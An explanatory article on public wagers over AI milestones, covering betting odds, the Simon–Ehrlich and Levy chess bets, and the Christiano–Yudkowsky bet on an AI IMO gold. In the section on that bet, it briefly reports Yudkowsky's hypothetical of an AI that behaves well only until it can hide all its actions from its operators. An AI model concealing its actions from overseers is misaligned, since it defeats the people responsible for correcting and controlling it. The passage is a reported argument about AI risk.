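# Public bets on AI milestones as a way to test strategic disagreements

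## What is a public bet on an AI milestone, and what is it for?

A public bet on an AI milestone is an openly announced wager between named people on whether AI will achieve a specific thing, or have a specific effect, by a set date. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a fellow sceptic, Andrew Ho, put up $240,000 against them. The terms are in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

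People make public bets on AI milestones because they disagree about how fast AI will advance or how dangerous it will be, and arguing has not resolved the disagreement. A public bet ties a forecast to a named person, whereas a prediction market combines the trades of many people, often anonymous, into one price.

### The parts of a bet

Each bet starts from a broad claim, in this case that AI will soon make the economy grow explosively. "Explosively" is too vague to judge, so the parties have to turn the claim into an event that someone can observe, which forecasters call operationalisation. MacAskill and Moll chose a rise of 15% in real GDP per person, measured from the previous peak. Without that baseline, a rebound from a deep slump could count as explosive growth. Written rules of this kind are called resolution criteria.

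A deadline protects the doubter, because without one the person who predicts the milestone can answer every challenge with "not yet". The stakes are what each side stands to lose. Careful bettors also name a third party to judge the result if they cannot agree on it, and settle in advance how and when the loser pays. In some bets the loser pays a fixed sum, and in others the amount depends on how wrong they were.

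### Odds and implied probability

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether an AI system will run a profitable restaurant by 2030 with no human manager. Ana thinks the chance is 40% and Ben thinks it is 10%. Ana stakes $100 that it will happen and Ben stakes $400 that it will not.

Ana thinks she has a 40% chance of winning $400 and a 60% chance of losing $100, so she expects to gain $160 − $60 = $100. Ben thinks he has a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $400, so he expects to gain $90 − $40 = $50. The bet only moves money from one to the other, but both expect a profit because they use different probabilities.

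A bet's implied probability is the probability at which neither side would expect to gain. If the believer stakes *a* and the doubter stakes *b*, it equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 100/500, or 20%. Each person's expected gain is the pot multiplied by the gap between their own probability and the implied one, which is $500 × 0.20 = $100 for Ana and $500 × 0.10 = $50 for Ben. So the bet attracts both of them only if the implied probability falls between their own probabilities. If Ben had thought the chance was 30%, he would have expected to lose $50 on these terms and should have declined. Ana could still have bet $35 against his $65, which implies 35%, but each would have expected to gain only $5 on a pot of $100.

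MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which also implies 20%. Someone who gave explosive growth a 30% chance, and so thought it unlikely, could sensibly have joined them. (The arithmetic leaves out interest, dislike of risk and the chance that a loser will not pay, all of which matter more when the money waits seven years.)

By the same reasoning, a bet can test whether a forecaster is sincere. In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver offered to bet one of his critics on Barack Obama's re-election, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted his blog, objected. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who co-writes Marginal Revolution, replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a well-designed bet would show that Silver was disinterested. Silver's model gave Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, a probability of 75% to 80%. If Silver believed that number, he should have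 been willing to take either side at those odds, and a coin toss could have decided which.

### What advocates claim for betting

Advocates think that betting forces vague claims into observable ones, makes careless talk costly and leaves a record.

In *Bets and Beliefs*, a later post on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok argued that betting makes people more precise. He quoted the writer Adam Ozimek, who had noticed that bloggers often convey an attitude towards a position without committing to a specific criticism of it. Two people who have to agree on the terms of a bet can't do this. "AI will transform the economy" could mean growth of 4% a year or 40%, and a bettor has to say which. This benefit can come before anyone wins the bet, and even if the two never agree on terms.

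A bet costs more, on average, for someone who is bluffing than for someone who knows the subject, so a willingness to bet signals honest belief. Tabarrok's title calls a bet a tax, and people should bluff less when bluffing is taxed. The economist Bryan Caplan, perhaps the most persistent advocate of public betting, wrote a code of conduct based on this idea, *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), on Econlib. People who take the oath promise to bet on, refine or recant a statement when challenged, and to assign probabilities whenever anyone asks. They also promise to state any caveats when they make a bet, to pay promptly if they lose without protesting that they were "really right", and not to shame the loser if they win. Caplan put a 3% probability on something in the oath being wrong.

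Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-writer, feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas in general. Caplan partly agreed in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on his newsletter Bet On It. He wrote that the duty does fall on people who think out loud, but only on those who then refuse to back down under constructive criticism. His reply assumes that the critics' objections are good. Someone with an unusual idea and little money may also go quiet even if they weren't bluffing.

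A public record of bets is useful because few people keep track of predictions. The American Prospect's *Pundit Accountability Project* observed that pundits make predictions with no fear that someone will systematically score them, and the people who do search the archives are usually looking for something embarrassing. Caplan keeps a public list of his wagers, and the forecasting platform Metaculus has based a series of questions on it. In *What a Bet Shows*, published on Bet On It, he granted that a single bet proves little and rested his case on his overall record, which was then 14 wins in 14 bets.

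A run like that is hard to interpret without knowing the odds. Someone who took only bets he was 95% likely to win would go 14 for 14 about half the time, while someone with a 50% chance on each bet would do so one time in 16,384. A list of wins also doesn't show which ones were close. Caplan bet in 2008 that no large member would leave the European Union by 2020, and Britain left 30 days after he had won. Readers of Bet On It have argued over whether this was luck. One held that Caplan deserved the win because the original dispute was about whether the union would collapse, so losing over a British exit would have been losing on a technicality.

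### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of metal

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a famous public bet on the prices of raw materials. Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to exhaust the planet's resources and drive up their prices. Simon expected people to respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes, which would bring prices back down. He let Ehrlich choose any raw materials for the bet, and Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

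Simon and Ehrlich put $200 on each metal and agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990, as Hannah Ritchie recounted in *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), for Our World in Data. The loser would pay the change in the value of the basket. These terms don't imply a single probability, and they were lopsided. The Independent Institute pointed out that Simon could win at most $1,000, if the metals became free, while his possible losses had no limit. The bet would also have been void if the United States had been at war on 24 September 1990, according to Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy's *Luck or Insight*, published by HumanProgress.

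All five prices fell. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07 and, according to Kestenbaum (2014), no note. Ehrlich paid but did not change his mind. "The bet doesn't mean anything," he said in a column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is going well as he passes the tenth floor. In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), the economist Robin Hanson complained that editorial writers kept calling for a bet on a more meaningful indicator, but none of them would make one.

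Price history since 1900 does not support Hanson's further claim that almost anyone who had bet as Simon did in the previous two centuries would have won. In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) replayed the bet for every ten-year window between 1900 and 2008, with equal sums in the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 windows. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for his side, and the one from 1998 to 2008 was the best. Because the windows overlap heavily, the percentage rests on only about eleven separate decades of prices, but it still shows that the outcome depended heavily on the starting year.

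The choice of measure can reverse the result again. Pooley and Tupy divided the metal prices by blue-collar hourly pay to find how long a person must work to buy the basket, and Simon then won 54.2% of 110 windows. When they removed the years in which they judged the United States to be at war, in the spirit of the escape clause, his share rose to 69.9%. However, this measure shows whether metal became easier to afford, which could happen without metal becoming less scarce because wages grew a great deal over the century.

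Ritchie drew the more useful conclusion that the bet was a poor test of either man's view. Both had theories about the long run, but over ten years prices also respond to recessions, cartels and wars. Metal prices were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the two men disagreed about, and over a single decade they were a noisy one. Ritchie thinks the evidence favours Simon, but on grounds the bet did not test. Prices in 2020 were not much different from those in 1900, although the world was producing 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year.

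Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon bets on 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004. One was the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026). Simon refused, saying that he wanted to bet on human welfare and that their offer was like betting on the condition of the running track instead of the athletes' times. In a 2021 analysis that Caplan discusses in *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It, Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon would have won nearly all the bets on the measures he preferred, such as life expectancy and food supply. Each side had offered bets that it expected to win based on its own theory.

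Caplan was struck by how much milder the 15 claims were than Ehrlich's earlier prophecies, and took this as proof that even the prospect of a bet makes people more reasonable. The historian Paul Sabin, whom Kestenbaum interviewed, suspected that the original bet made everyone else less reasonable by helping to frame environmental debate as a contest between certain catastrophe and no problem at all.

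### David Levy's chess bet

An early bet on an AI milestone began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy answered that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not, and their host, Donald Michie, another leading AI researcher, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

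Levy was earning £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled that he was certain of winning and had picked the stake arbitrarily. Other computer scientists joined later and Michie doubled his own share, which brought the total to £1,250, but nobody wrote any of it down.

The deciding match took place in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, which ran on a CDC Cyber 176 mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Levy had noticed that programs calculated a few moves ahead very well but no further, so he made quiet moves whose point would emerge only much later. He nearly lost the first game before drawing it, lost the fourth after choosing a reckless opening, and won the match 3½ to 1½. Only three of the four people who had bet against him ever paid.

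McCarthy sent his cheque with a friendly letter. He explained that he did not mind losing because he had expected an intelligent program, and the progress had come from brute force, with machines examining enormous numbers of positions without much understanding of any. The bet had set no condition about method, and Caplan's oath would have had him declare this sort of caveat in 1968. His remark still had some merit, because he cared about machine intelligence and chess turned out to be a weaker proxy for it than he had supposed.

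Levy won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. By then he could see that programs were catching up with him and wanted no more bets, so he and the magazine *Omni* offered a $5,000 prize to the first team whose program could beat him. Deep Thought did so in 1989 by four games to none, the score Levy had predicted. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Thirteen years earlier, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat a world champion. McCarthy had correctly expected a program to beat Levy, but it happened 11 years later than he had bet. Levy was right about the date, but his win did not support his broader claim, made in 1973, that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

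### Why disputes about AI attract bets

People can't check their answers to the main strategic questions about AI every year, as Simon and Ehrlich could check their prices, or in an afternoon, as chess players can by finishing a game. They disagree about whether humans can keep control of systems more capable than themselves, and about how abrupt takeoff will be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People may find out how abrupt it is only once it is under way, after governments and companies have made the choices that depended on the answer.

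Other questions may never be answered. If AI were to kill everyone, nobody would be left to collect, and if it does not, a person who put the risk at 10% can fairly say she expected survival. Claims about what a different policy would have achieved are no easier to test, because a bet on the effects of a pause in AI development lapses if nobody pauses.

So people who want evidence early enough to affect decisions look for a nearer milestone on which their views already diverge. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about takeoff, bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal in a mathematics contest for school students. An early result like this is evidence about the larger question only to the extent that the two views predicted different results.

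## Does taking or refusing a bet show what a person believes?

People who treat a bet as evidence of belief assume that a person takes a bet only if she expects to gain from it. Ana's bet that an AI would run a profitable restaurant had an implied probability of 20%, so she could expect to gain only if she put the chance above 20%. They conclude that she did, since she took the bet, and by the same reasoning that Ben put the chance below 20%.

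A second argument is that refusing a bet can show that a person doesn't believe what she says. If she says an event is 40% likely but turns down a bet on it at odds implying 20%, she is refusing a bet that she should expect to profit from, so she probably doesn't believe her own estimate. Caplan makes this argument in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, where he wrote that a normal person who will not back his words with money is being "shifty as a weasel". In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), he added that people who refuse all bets know, deep down, that they don't understand their subject.

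Both arguments depend on the premise that people accept bets when they expect to gain money and refuse them when they don't. People often don't behave this way, and even when they do, accepting a bet shows less about what they believe than it seems to.

### A limit on belief

Ana's acceptance is consistent with a belief of 21% or 99%, so it sets only a lower limit on her belief. That limit depends on the odds. In 2013 Cowen bet Caplan $10 against $1 that US unemployment would not fall below 5% before September 2033 (terms reprinted by Caplan on Econlib, 2016). Cowen could expect to gain only if he was more than 91% sure (10/11), while Caplan needed to see only more than a 9% chance of a fall below 5%. On the simple argument, the bet therefore narrows the range of Cowen's possible beliefs much more than Caplan's.

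A person may even take a bet they expect to lose. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid AI progress. Barnett said he would probably lose the version that ran to 2030. But he was risking $500 to win $1,500, so he would profit on average if his chance of winning was above 25%. A later bet by the AI critic Gary Marcus came with a note that readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds.

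Bettors can show more of what they believe by also publishing their probabilities. Before their mathematics bet, Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%". In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit for winning. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

### Pride and publicity

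In February 2016 the journalist Steve Pearlstein bet Caplan $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican presidential nomination. Caplan (2016), writing after he won the bet, reported that betting markets had given Cruz about a 10% chance at the time. If Cruz had won, the same $50 would have earned Pearlstein about $450 on a market instead of $50. Either he hadn't checked the market price or he wanted something other than money, and one reader suggested that he valued the publicity.

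Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution in 2013 that small personal bets were mostly expressive, like loyalty to a sports team, and that their reward was pride. A reader of Bet On It wrote that if he thought an event 20% likely, he would still refuse a public bet on it at 4.1 to 1. The odds would be slightly in his favour, but he would have to concede in public four times out of five.

Pride can go into the arithmetic as an extra stake. Suppose a bettor risks *a* dollars to win *b*, and would pay *W* to be publicly right and *L* to avoid being publicly wrong. She breaks even at a probability of (*a* + *L*)/(*a* + *L* + *b* + *W*). If Cowen had valued being right and not being wrong at $50 each, his threshold on the unemployment bet would have been 60/111, or 54%, instead of 91%. Caplan read the odds as a sign of extreme confidence, and one of his readers replied that a man so sure would have bet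 more than $10. The $50 is invented, but any sum much larger than the stakes has the same effect. It turns a bet at long odds into something close to an even bet on reputation. A small public bet is therefore decent evidence that the bettor expects to win and poor evidence of how strongly. (Cowen did agree to 10 to 1 in public, which is a statement of confidence in its own right.)

Reputation doesn't matter equally to everyone, though. The same reader thought that Ehrlich, having already lost to Simon once, would happily have accepted an expected loss of $10,000 for a 10% chance of winning a rematch.

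Tabarrok replied to Cowen that small bets do change what people say, which is one reason prediction markets with small stakes work well. This is compatible with Cowen's point about pride, since fear of embarrassment can also make people careful. But once observers treat betting as a mark of sincerity, some people will bet to look sincere. One person who took up Barnett and Besiroglu's offer said his goal was to convince people he took his beliefs seriously. He may well have been sincere, but sincere beliefs can be wrong. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, gave an extreme example, remarking that nobody shows stronger belief than a suicide bomber.

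### Hedges and large stakes

The economics blogger Noah Smith once made bets with two people who each thought him an idiot for doing so. According to Tabarrok, Smith had arranged the bets so that he could not lose. Smith's *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) argues more generally that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns, so a bet can work as insurance. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. He would not mind losing, because his life's work would then be sound, and if black holes didn't exist, he would at least have won a bet.

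Suppose Ana manages restaurants and would be short of money if AI did her job. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, she gains from staking $100 against $400 that it will happen as long as she thinks the probability is above 11%. If AI instead made everyone rich, and a dollar would be worth half as much to her, the probability would have to be above 33%. An observer who sees only the bet cannot tell these cases apart. Philosophers call this state-dependent utility, and Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, treats it as the main problem for any attempt to identify beliefs from preferences. The problem is worse than usual for bets on AI, because the milestone itself may change what money is worth.

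Smith had said that a finance course spends months teaching students to think about whole portfolios, so Caplan asked why anyone would expect ordinary people to do it. He argued that people consider each question separately, so someone who bets on inflation is thinking about inflation, not their whole portfolio. This seems right for a $50 bet between bloggers, but less convincing for sums that a person would notice losing.

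When the stakes are larger, pride has little influence on whether people bet, but caution has more. Suppose Ana and Ben each have savings of $50,000 and care about proportional changes, so that halving their savings would hurt as much as doubling them would please. Ana now stakes $10,000 against Ben's $40,000. The implied probability is still 20%, but Ana should accept only if she puts the chance above about 27%, and Ben only if he puts it below about 10%. If Ben thought it was 15%, he would expect to gain $2,500 but would still be right to refuse, because losing would take four-fifths of his savings. If they each had $5 million, both thresholds would be close to 20%.

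Risk aversion is a weaker excuse for refusing a small bet than a large one. A commenter on Econlib (2016) pointed out that some people won't risk a tiny part of their wealth on a claim, yet will support laws that restrict other people's freedom based on the same claim.

### What Cowen said after losing

Cowen wrote in 2013 that whom people marry, how much money they spend and how they use their time reveal their beliefs better than bets do. He also asked why anyone with real foresight was not running a successful hedge fund. Caplan answered that nobody can deduce a stranger's views on economic policy from his investments, let alone his views on the Fermi paradox. As for the hedge fund, if share prices already reflect the fall in unemployment that a forecaster expects, he has no reason to buy shares, but he could still profit by betting against someone who disagrees. One reader accepted this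 reasoning but concluded that a bettor who knows only what market prices already reflect has merely found a sucker.

Caplan won the bet when US unemployment fell to 4.9% in January 2016, almost 18 years before the deadline. In Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016), Cowen conceded that he had put too much weight on the unemployment rate. The share of the population in work had recovered much less, which he took as a sign of lasting damage to the labour market. He also argued that betting locks people into positions, makes them root for an outcome, turns the result into a matter of relative status and puts the winner in a mood to celebrate. He wrote that, as the only one admitting to mistakes, "I feel I'm the one who won the bet."

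In Noahpinion's *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016), Smith argued that Caplan had won in spirit as well as on the bet's terms. Baby boomers had begun to retire during the recession, which lowered Cowen's measure. Among people of working age, about 75% of the fall in employment had reversed. Smith allowed that the remaining quarter might support Cowen.

Caplan answered each of the complaints about betting on Econlib. He wrote that being locked in means having stated a position clearly, and that rooting for an outcome does no harm if neither party can affect it. He agreed that a bet affects the parties' status and thought it should, because a loss is a reason to trust the loser's theory and judgement less. He added that pundits who never specify what would count as victory celebrate all the time.

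Caplan's answer on lock-in seems too quick, because a bettor can be clear about his position on the day of the bet and still not feel free to change it later. One of Caplan's readers noted that a bettor who changes his mind can buy his way out or bet the other way with someone else. Another replied that people already find it hard to abandon views they have stated in public, and that a bet makes this harder because they can now win or lose. If the second reader is right, an accepted bet is evidence of what someone believed when he made it, but it may make his later statements on the subject less reliable. Several readers also noticed that Cowen raised these objections only after he had lost, although his doubts about what bets reveal went back to 2013.

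### Why sincere people refuse

The economist Scott Sumner gave a clear counterexample to Caplan's claim about refusals. Before the 2024 US election, he wrote that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. As he recalled on Econlib that December, betting markets put those chances at 60% to 65% and 25% to 30%. At 30 cents for a contract paying a dollar, a bet on the popular vote had an expected profit of 67% by his estimate. He didn't bet because a small win wasn't worth the trouble of opening an account, and a large bet would have risked money that was also his wife's.

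Sumner also expected that if he bet with one stranger, many others would demand bets too, and some of them might not pay. Since he would pay if he lost, the risk of default could only hurt him. If Ana thought Ben had a one in four chance of defaulting, she would need a 25% chance of winning, instead of 20%, to make betting for his $400 worthwhile.

An offer can also change the mind of the person who receives it. Suppose Ana thinks the restaurant is 40% likely to succeed, and an engineer at the company building the AI offers to bet against it at 20%. If she thinks he would be three times as likely to make the offer when the project was going badly, her estimate should fall to 18% and she should decline, even though she was sincere when she said 40%. One of Caplan's readers lost three or four bets to his brother as a teenager, each on something the reader had been completely sure about. He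 concluded that when his brother was willing to bet, his brother was probably right.

An onlooker can't easily tell these motives apart. In 2009 the economist Gregory Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet that US output in 2013 would be at least 15.6% higher than in 2008, as the Obama administration had forecast. Krugman didn't take the bet, and output grew by just under 6.3%. Sumner wrote in The Money Illusion's *Who predicted what, when and why* that Krugman had been wise to avoid the bet. Krugman may have doubted the forecast, or he may have had reasons like those Sumner later gave for himself.

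### Money tied up for years

Bets on AI often run for a decade, which gives people another reason to refuse. When Caplan announced his win over Cowen, one reader said he would not bet with Caplan even on a sure thing, because Caplan held the other person's money until the bet ended.

Lost interest can be enough to rule out a bet. Suppose Ana and Ben give their $100 and $400 to a friend for ten years without interest, while savings accounts pay 5% a year. Ben's $400 would grow to about $652 in the bank, but the whole pot is only $500, so he would end up with less by betting, even if he were certain to win. On these terms, no odds suit both people unless their probabilities are at least 63 percentage points apart, and Ana's and Ben's are 30 apart. If each keeps their stake until the end, they avoid most of this cost, but they again risk not being paid.

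Prediction markets have the same difficulty. When Manifold, a site where people trade in play money, opened a market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky question, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. He called the bet a steal but complained that it would lock up his balance. A reply on the site's behalf listed possible remedies, including an interest-free loan covering the first part of each bet, which the trader could use elsewhere until the market closed. The site could also lend against the value of long-term positions, charge a fee on idle balances, or open short-term markets on what the long-term market's price would be in a few months.

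In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Besiroglu proposed a remedy that two people betting privately could use. They bet on the long-term question but agree to review the bet after a fixed period, five years in his example. Each then gives a current probability to a trusted intermediary, who reveals both at once. Either person can then end the bet, with a payout based on how far the average of the two probabilities has moved from the original odds.

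Ana and Ben's $500 pot starts at 20%. If Ana reports 50% and Ben 30% after the agreed period, the average is 40%. It has moved 20 points towards Ana, so Ben pays her 20% of the pot, or $100, and neither has to wait for the restaurant.

Ben could save money by lying. If he reported 10%, the average would be 30% and he would owe only $50. To prevent this, Besiroglu would require both people to accept a follow-up bet at the probability they report. Ana could then bet against Ben at 10% on something he really thinks is 30% likely. He would expect to lose $100 on a second $500 pot. In this example, a lie costs more than it saves if the follow-up pot is more than half the size of the original, which fits Besiroglu's warning that the follow-up bets must be fairly large.

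The procedure shortens the wait by replacing a bet on the event, for the time being, with a bet on how likely two people will later think it is. One reader asked why opponents who think each other irrational should move closer to the truth on a question that nothing has tested, and recommended looking for disagreements that events will settle sooner. Another pointed out that money could change hands even if nobody had learned anything. Ana and Ben began at 40% and 10%, which average 25%, but bet at 20%. If neither changes their mind, Ben still owes Ana $25 at the review. Besiroglu answered that whoever gets the better odds has an advantage in any bet. That is true, but an onlooker could still mistake the $25 for a sign that the evidence had shifted in Ana's favor.

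Barnett and Besiroglu offered these contracts, with reviews every two years, as an option in their 2022 bet. They would bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven AI milestones would be reached by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour. They posted the offer on LessWrong, where many readers expected AI to advance quickly, but only two people accepted. Barnett later decided his predictions had been poor and was surprised that more people had not bet against him. A reader asked whether this showed a gap between what people believed and what they said they believed.

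The terms do little to support that suspicion. The post that Barnett and Besiroglu were answering had put the chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years at over 30%, whereas the 2030 bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure of seeing two milestones. The milestones were much easier to reach than dangerous AI, but one critic, who put the required confidence at 70%, still called that a big jump from 30%. A winner would also have earned 33% in nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year. The even-odds version was more attractive, and Barnett attributed the lack of takers to few people realising how weak some of the benchmarks were. He had not examined them properly himself before staking money on them, so the silence of people who merely scrolled past the offer is poor evidence of what they believed.

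### Reading a yes, a no and a counter-offer

Accepting a bet is more informative than refusing one because most people refuse most bets. Suppose sincere people accept one public challenge in five and bluffers accept one in twenty. An observer who initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing should raise the chance of sincerity to 80% if the speaker accepts. If the speaker refuses, the chance of bluffing rises only to 54%. These rates are made up, but the imbalance remains whenever sincere people have many reasons to decline.

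Accepting a bet shows that the bettor thinks her side is at least about as likely to win as the odds imply, but only if the stakes are large enough to outweigh pride, small enough not to frighten her, and unrelated to her other interests. Refusing is stronger evidence of what a person believes when the other side has removed the usual excuses, for instance by letting the speaker choose the odds, the measure and the person who holds the money. Caplan concedes on Bet On It that anyone can propose terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them, and that a bet carries weight because both sides agree to it.

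A counter-offer can reveal more about a person's belief than accepting or refusing a bet. If Ben will bet against the restaurant at 20% but not at 12%, his estimate probably lies between the two. A counter-offer that changes the measure can also show what the two sides disagree about. In May 2009 Caplan offered to bet that the European unemployment rate would average at least one percentage point above the American rate over the next decade. The Australian economist John Quiggin replied, in *Betting with Bryan Caplan* (2009), that he would accept if prisoners counted as unemployed. By his estimate that would add about 1.5 points to the American rate and 0.2 to the European one, enough to eliminate the gap Caplan was betting on. Quiggin's condition suggests that he objected less to Caplan's forecast than to the official rate as a measure of how many people were without work. Two days later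 they agreed to a bet on slightly revised terms. A commenter on Quiggin's *Bet with Bryan Caplan* (2009) predicted that the loser would never admit to being wrong, even if he admitted to losing.

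## How did Christiano and Yudkowsky come to bet on a mathematics competition, and who won?

Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The bet grew out of a much larger argument between him and Christiano about AI takeoff. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long warned that AI could kill everyone. Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, also took that danger seriously, but he expected AI to transform the economy first. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected no such warning. In the debate transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he wrote that growth might stay at 5% a year until "everybody falls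 over dead in 3 seconds". He agreed that the technology improves in small steps, but thought its effects could still arrive suddenly. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

### From a quarrel to a number

Yudkowsky had also referred to people "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and by the language model GPT-3. Christiano objected in the comments on the transcript in November 2021. He thought GPT-3 had come closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. But he wrote that nobody could tell who had been surprised unless both of them made predictions in advance, so he offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky wanted. Otherwise, he argued, they would still be disagreeing in five years, each saying that hindsight favoured him.

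Christiano and Yudkowsky came to mathematics almost by chance, after Christiano mentioned automated theorem proving as a convenient early indicator of what large models could do. Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about feats that are impressive but not profitable, and asked what Christiano thought a theorem prover shouldn't be able to do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thought was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess was that in five years automated provers would solve 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and a type of inequality that machines handle well.

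IMO contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest. The score needed for gold changes from year to year, but is usually equivalent to about five complete solutions and sometimes only four.

Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving lacked one enabling idea, as computer Go had until AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search. He had no trend to cite, but existing theorem-proving algorithms seemed a bit odd to him. He said he would not be surprised if AI started solving theorem-proving problems in 2023 and succeeded at the IMO in 2024. Christiano gave a gold in 2024 about a 1% chance, soon raised that to perhaps 2%, and put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 below 4%.

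A reader pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled their figure, answering that his own probability was at least 16% and that he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher. He also admitted that the size of his disagreement with Christiano made him nervous, and that on reflection he had probably moved some way towards Christiano's view.

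Christiano had been relying on his memory of the 2008 IMO, which he attended, so he then went through the ten exams from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. He thought a gold seemed possible in two of the years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He mainly learned how often four complete solutions had been enough for a gold. Within a week of first stating a number, he raised his forecast for a gold to 8%, without having seen any new progress in AI.

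Yudkowsky also criticized this kind of forecast more generally. He wrote that people who say something will not happen in the next ten years are usually right for a while, but they keep saying it until shortly before it happens. He doubted that anyone could rule out an advance more than about two years ahead, except in very clear cases. Christiano replied that his own horizon varied, and that for theorem proving he would rule out advances only about four years ahead, because so little money had gone into the field that someone could scale it up very quickly. The golds came three years and eight months later, so even this horizon was slightly too long.

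### The terms of February 2022

Christiano wrote up the predictions in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, shortly after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved a few olympiad problems. They staked credit as forecasters instead of money. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) could earn a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%.

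Christiano made a second forecast, which he considered closer to his real opinion. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at any of the four contests. He would have preferred to choose the problem after seeing the paper, but thought it better to commit to a rule:

- The hardest problem is normally problem 6.
- It is problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry.
- It is also problem 3 if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra.

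The rule reflects his view of what is difficult for machines. He thought a program could solve most IMO geometry problems without AI, and many algebra problems by routine calculation. Combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things, often need a new trick. School students who solve the hardest problems tend to be the ones who win golds, but a machine might win one through a lucky set of routine problems, so Christiano felt he had to put the probability of a gold so much higher.

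Commenters on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* objected to this pair of numbers from both directions. One thought that solving the "hardest" problem was more likely than a gold, because problem setters do not try to make problems hard for machines. In 2005, for instance, a standard algebraic tool could have solved problem 3 in one line. Another, who had won a silver medal at the IMO and served on the jury of a harder competition, argued that a gold was far more likely than 8% if 4% was right for the hardest problem. On the 2015 paper, he said, a program with dedicated tools for geometry and equations might have solved the five easiest problems and scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. The systems that won golds in 2025 used a different method, but they also scored 35 and failed on a combinatorics problem 6.

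Christiano also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind if an AI won gold. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that a gold so soon would suggest that progress depends more on how much effort people choose to put in and less on gradual improvement as models grow. It would also support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, because Christiano believed he understood the situation well enough for his surprise to count as evidence. Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for having given the outcome twice Christiano's probability.

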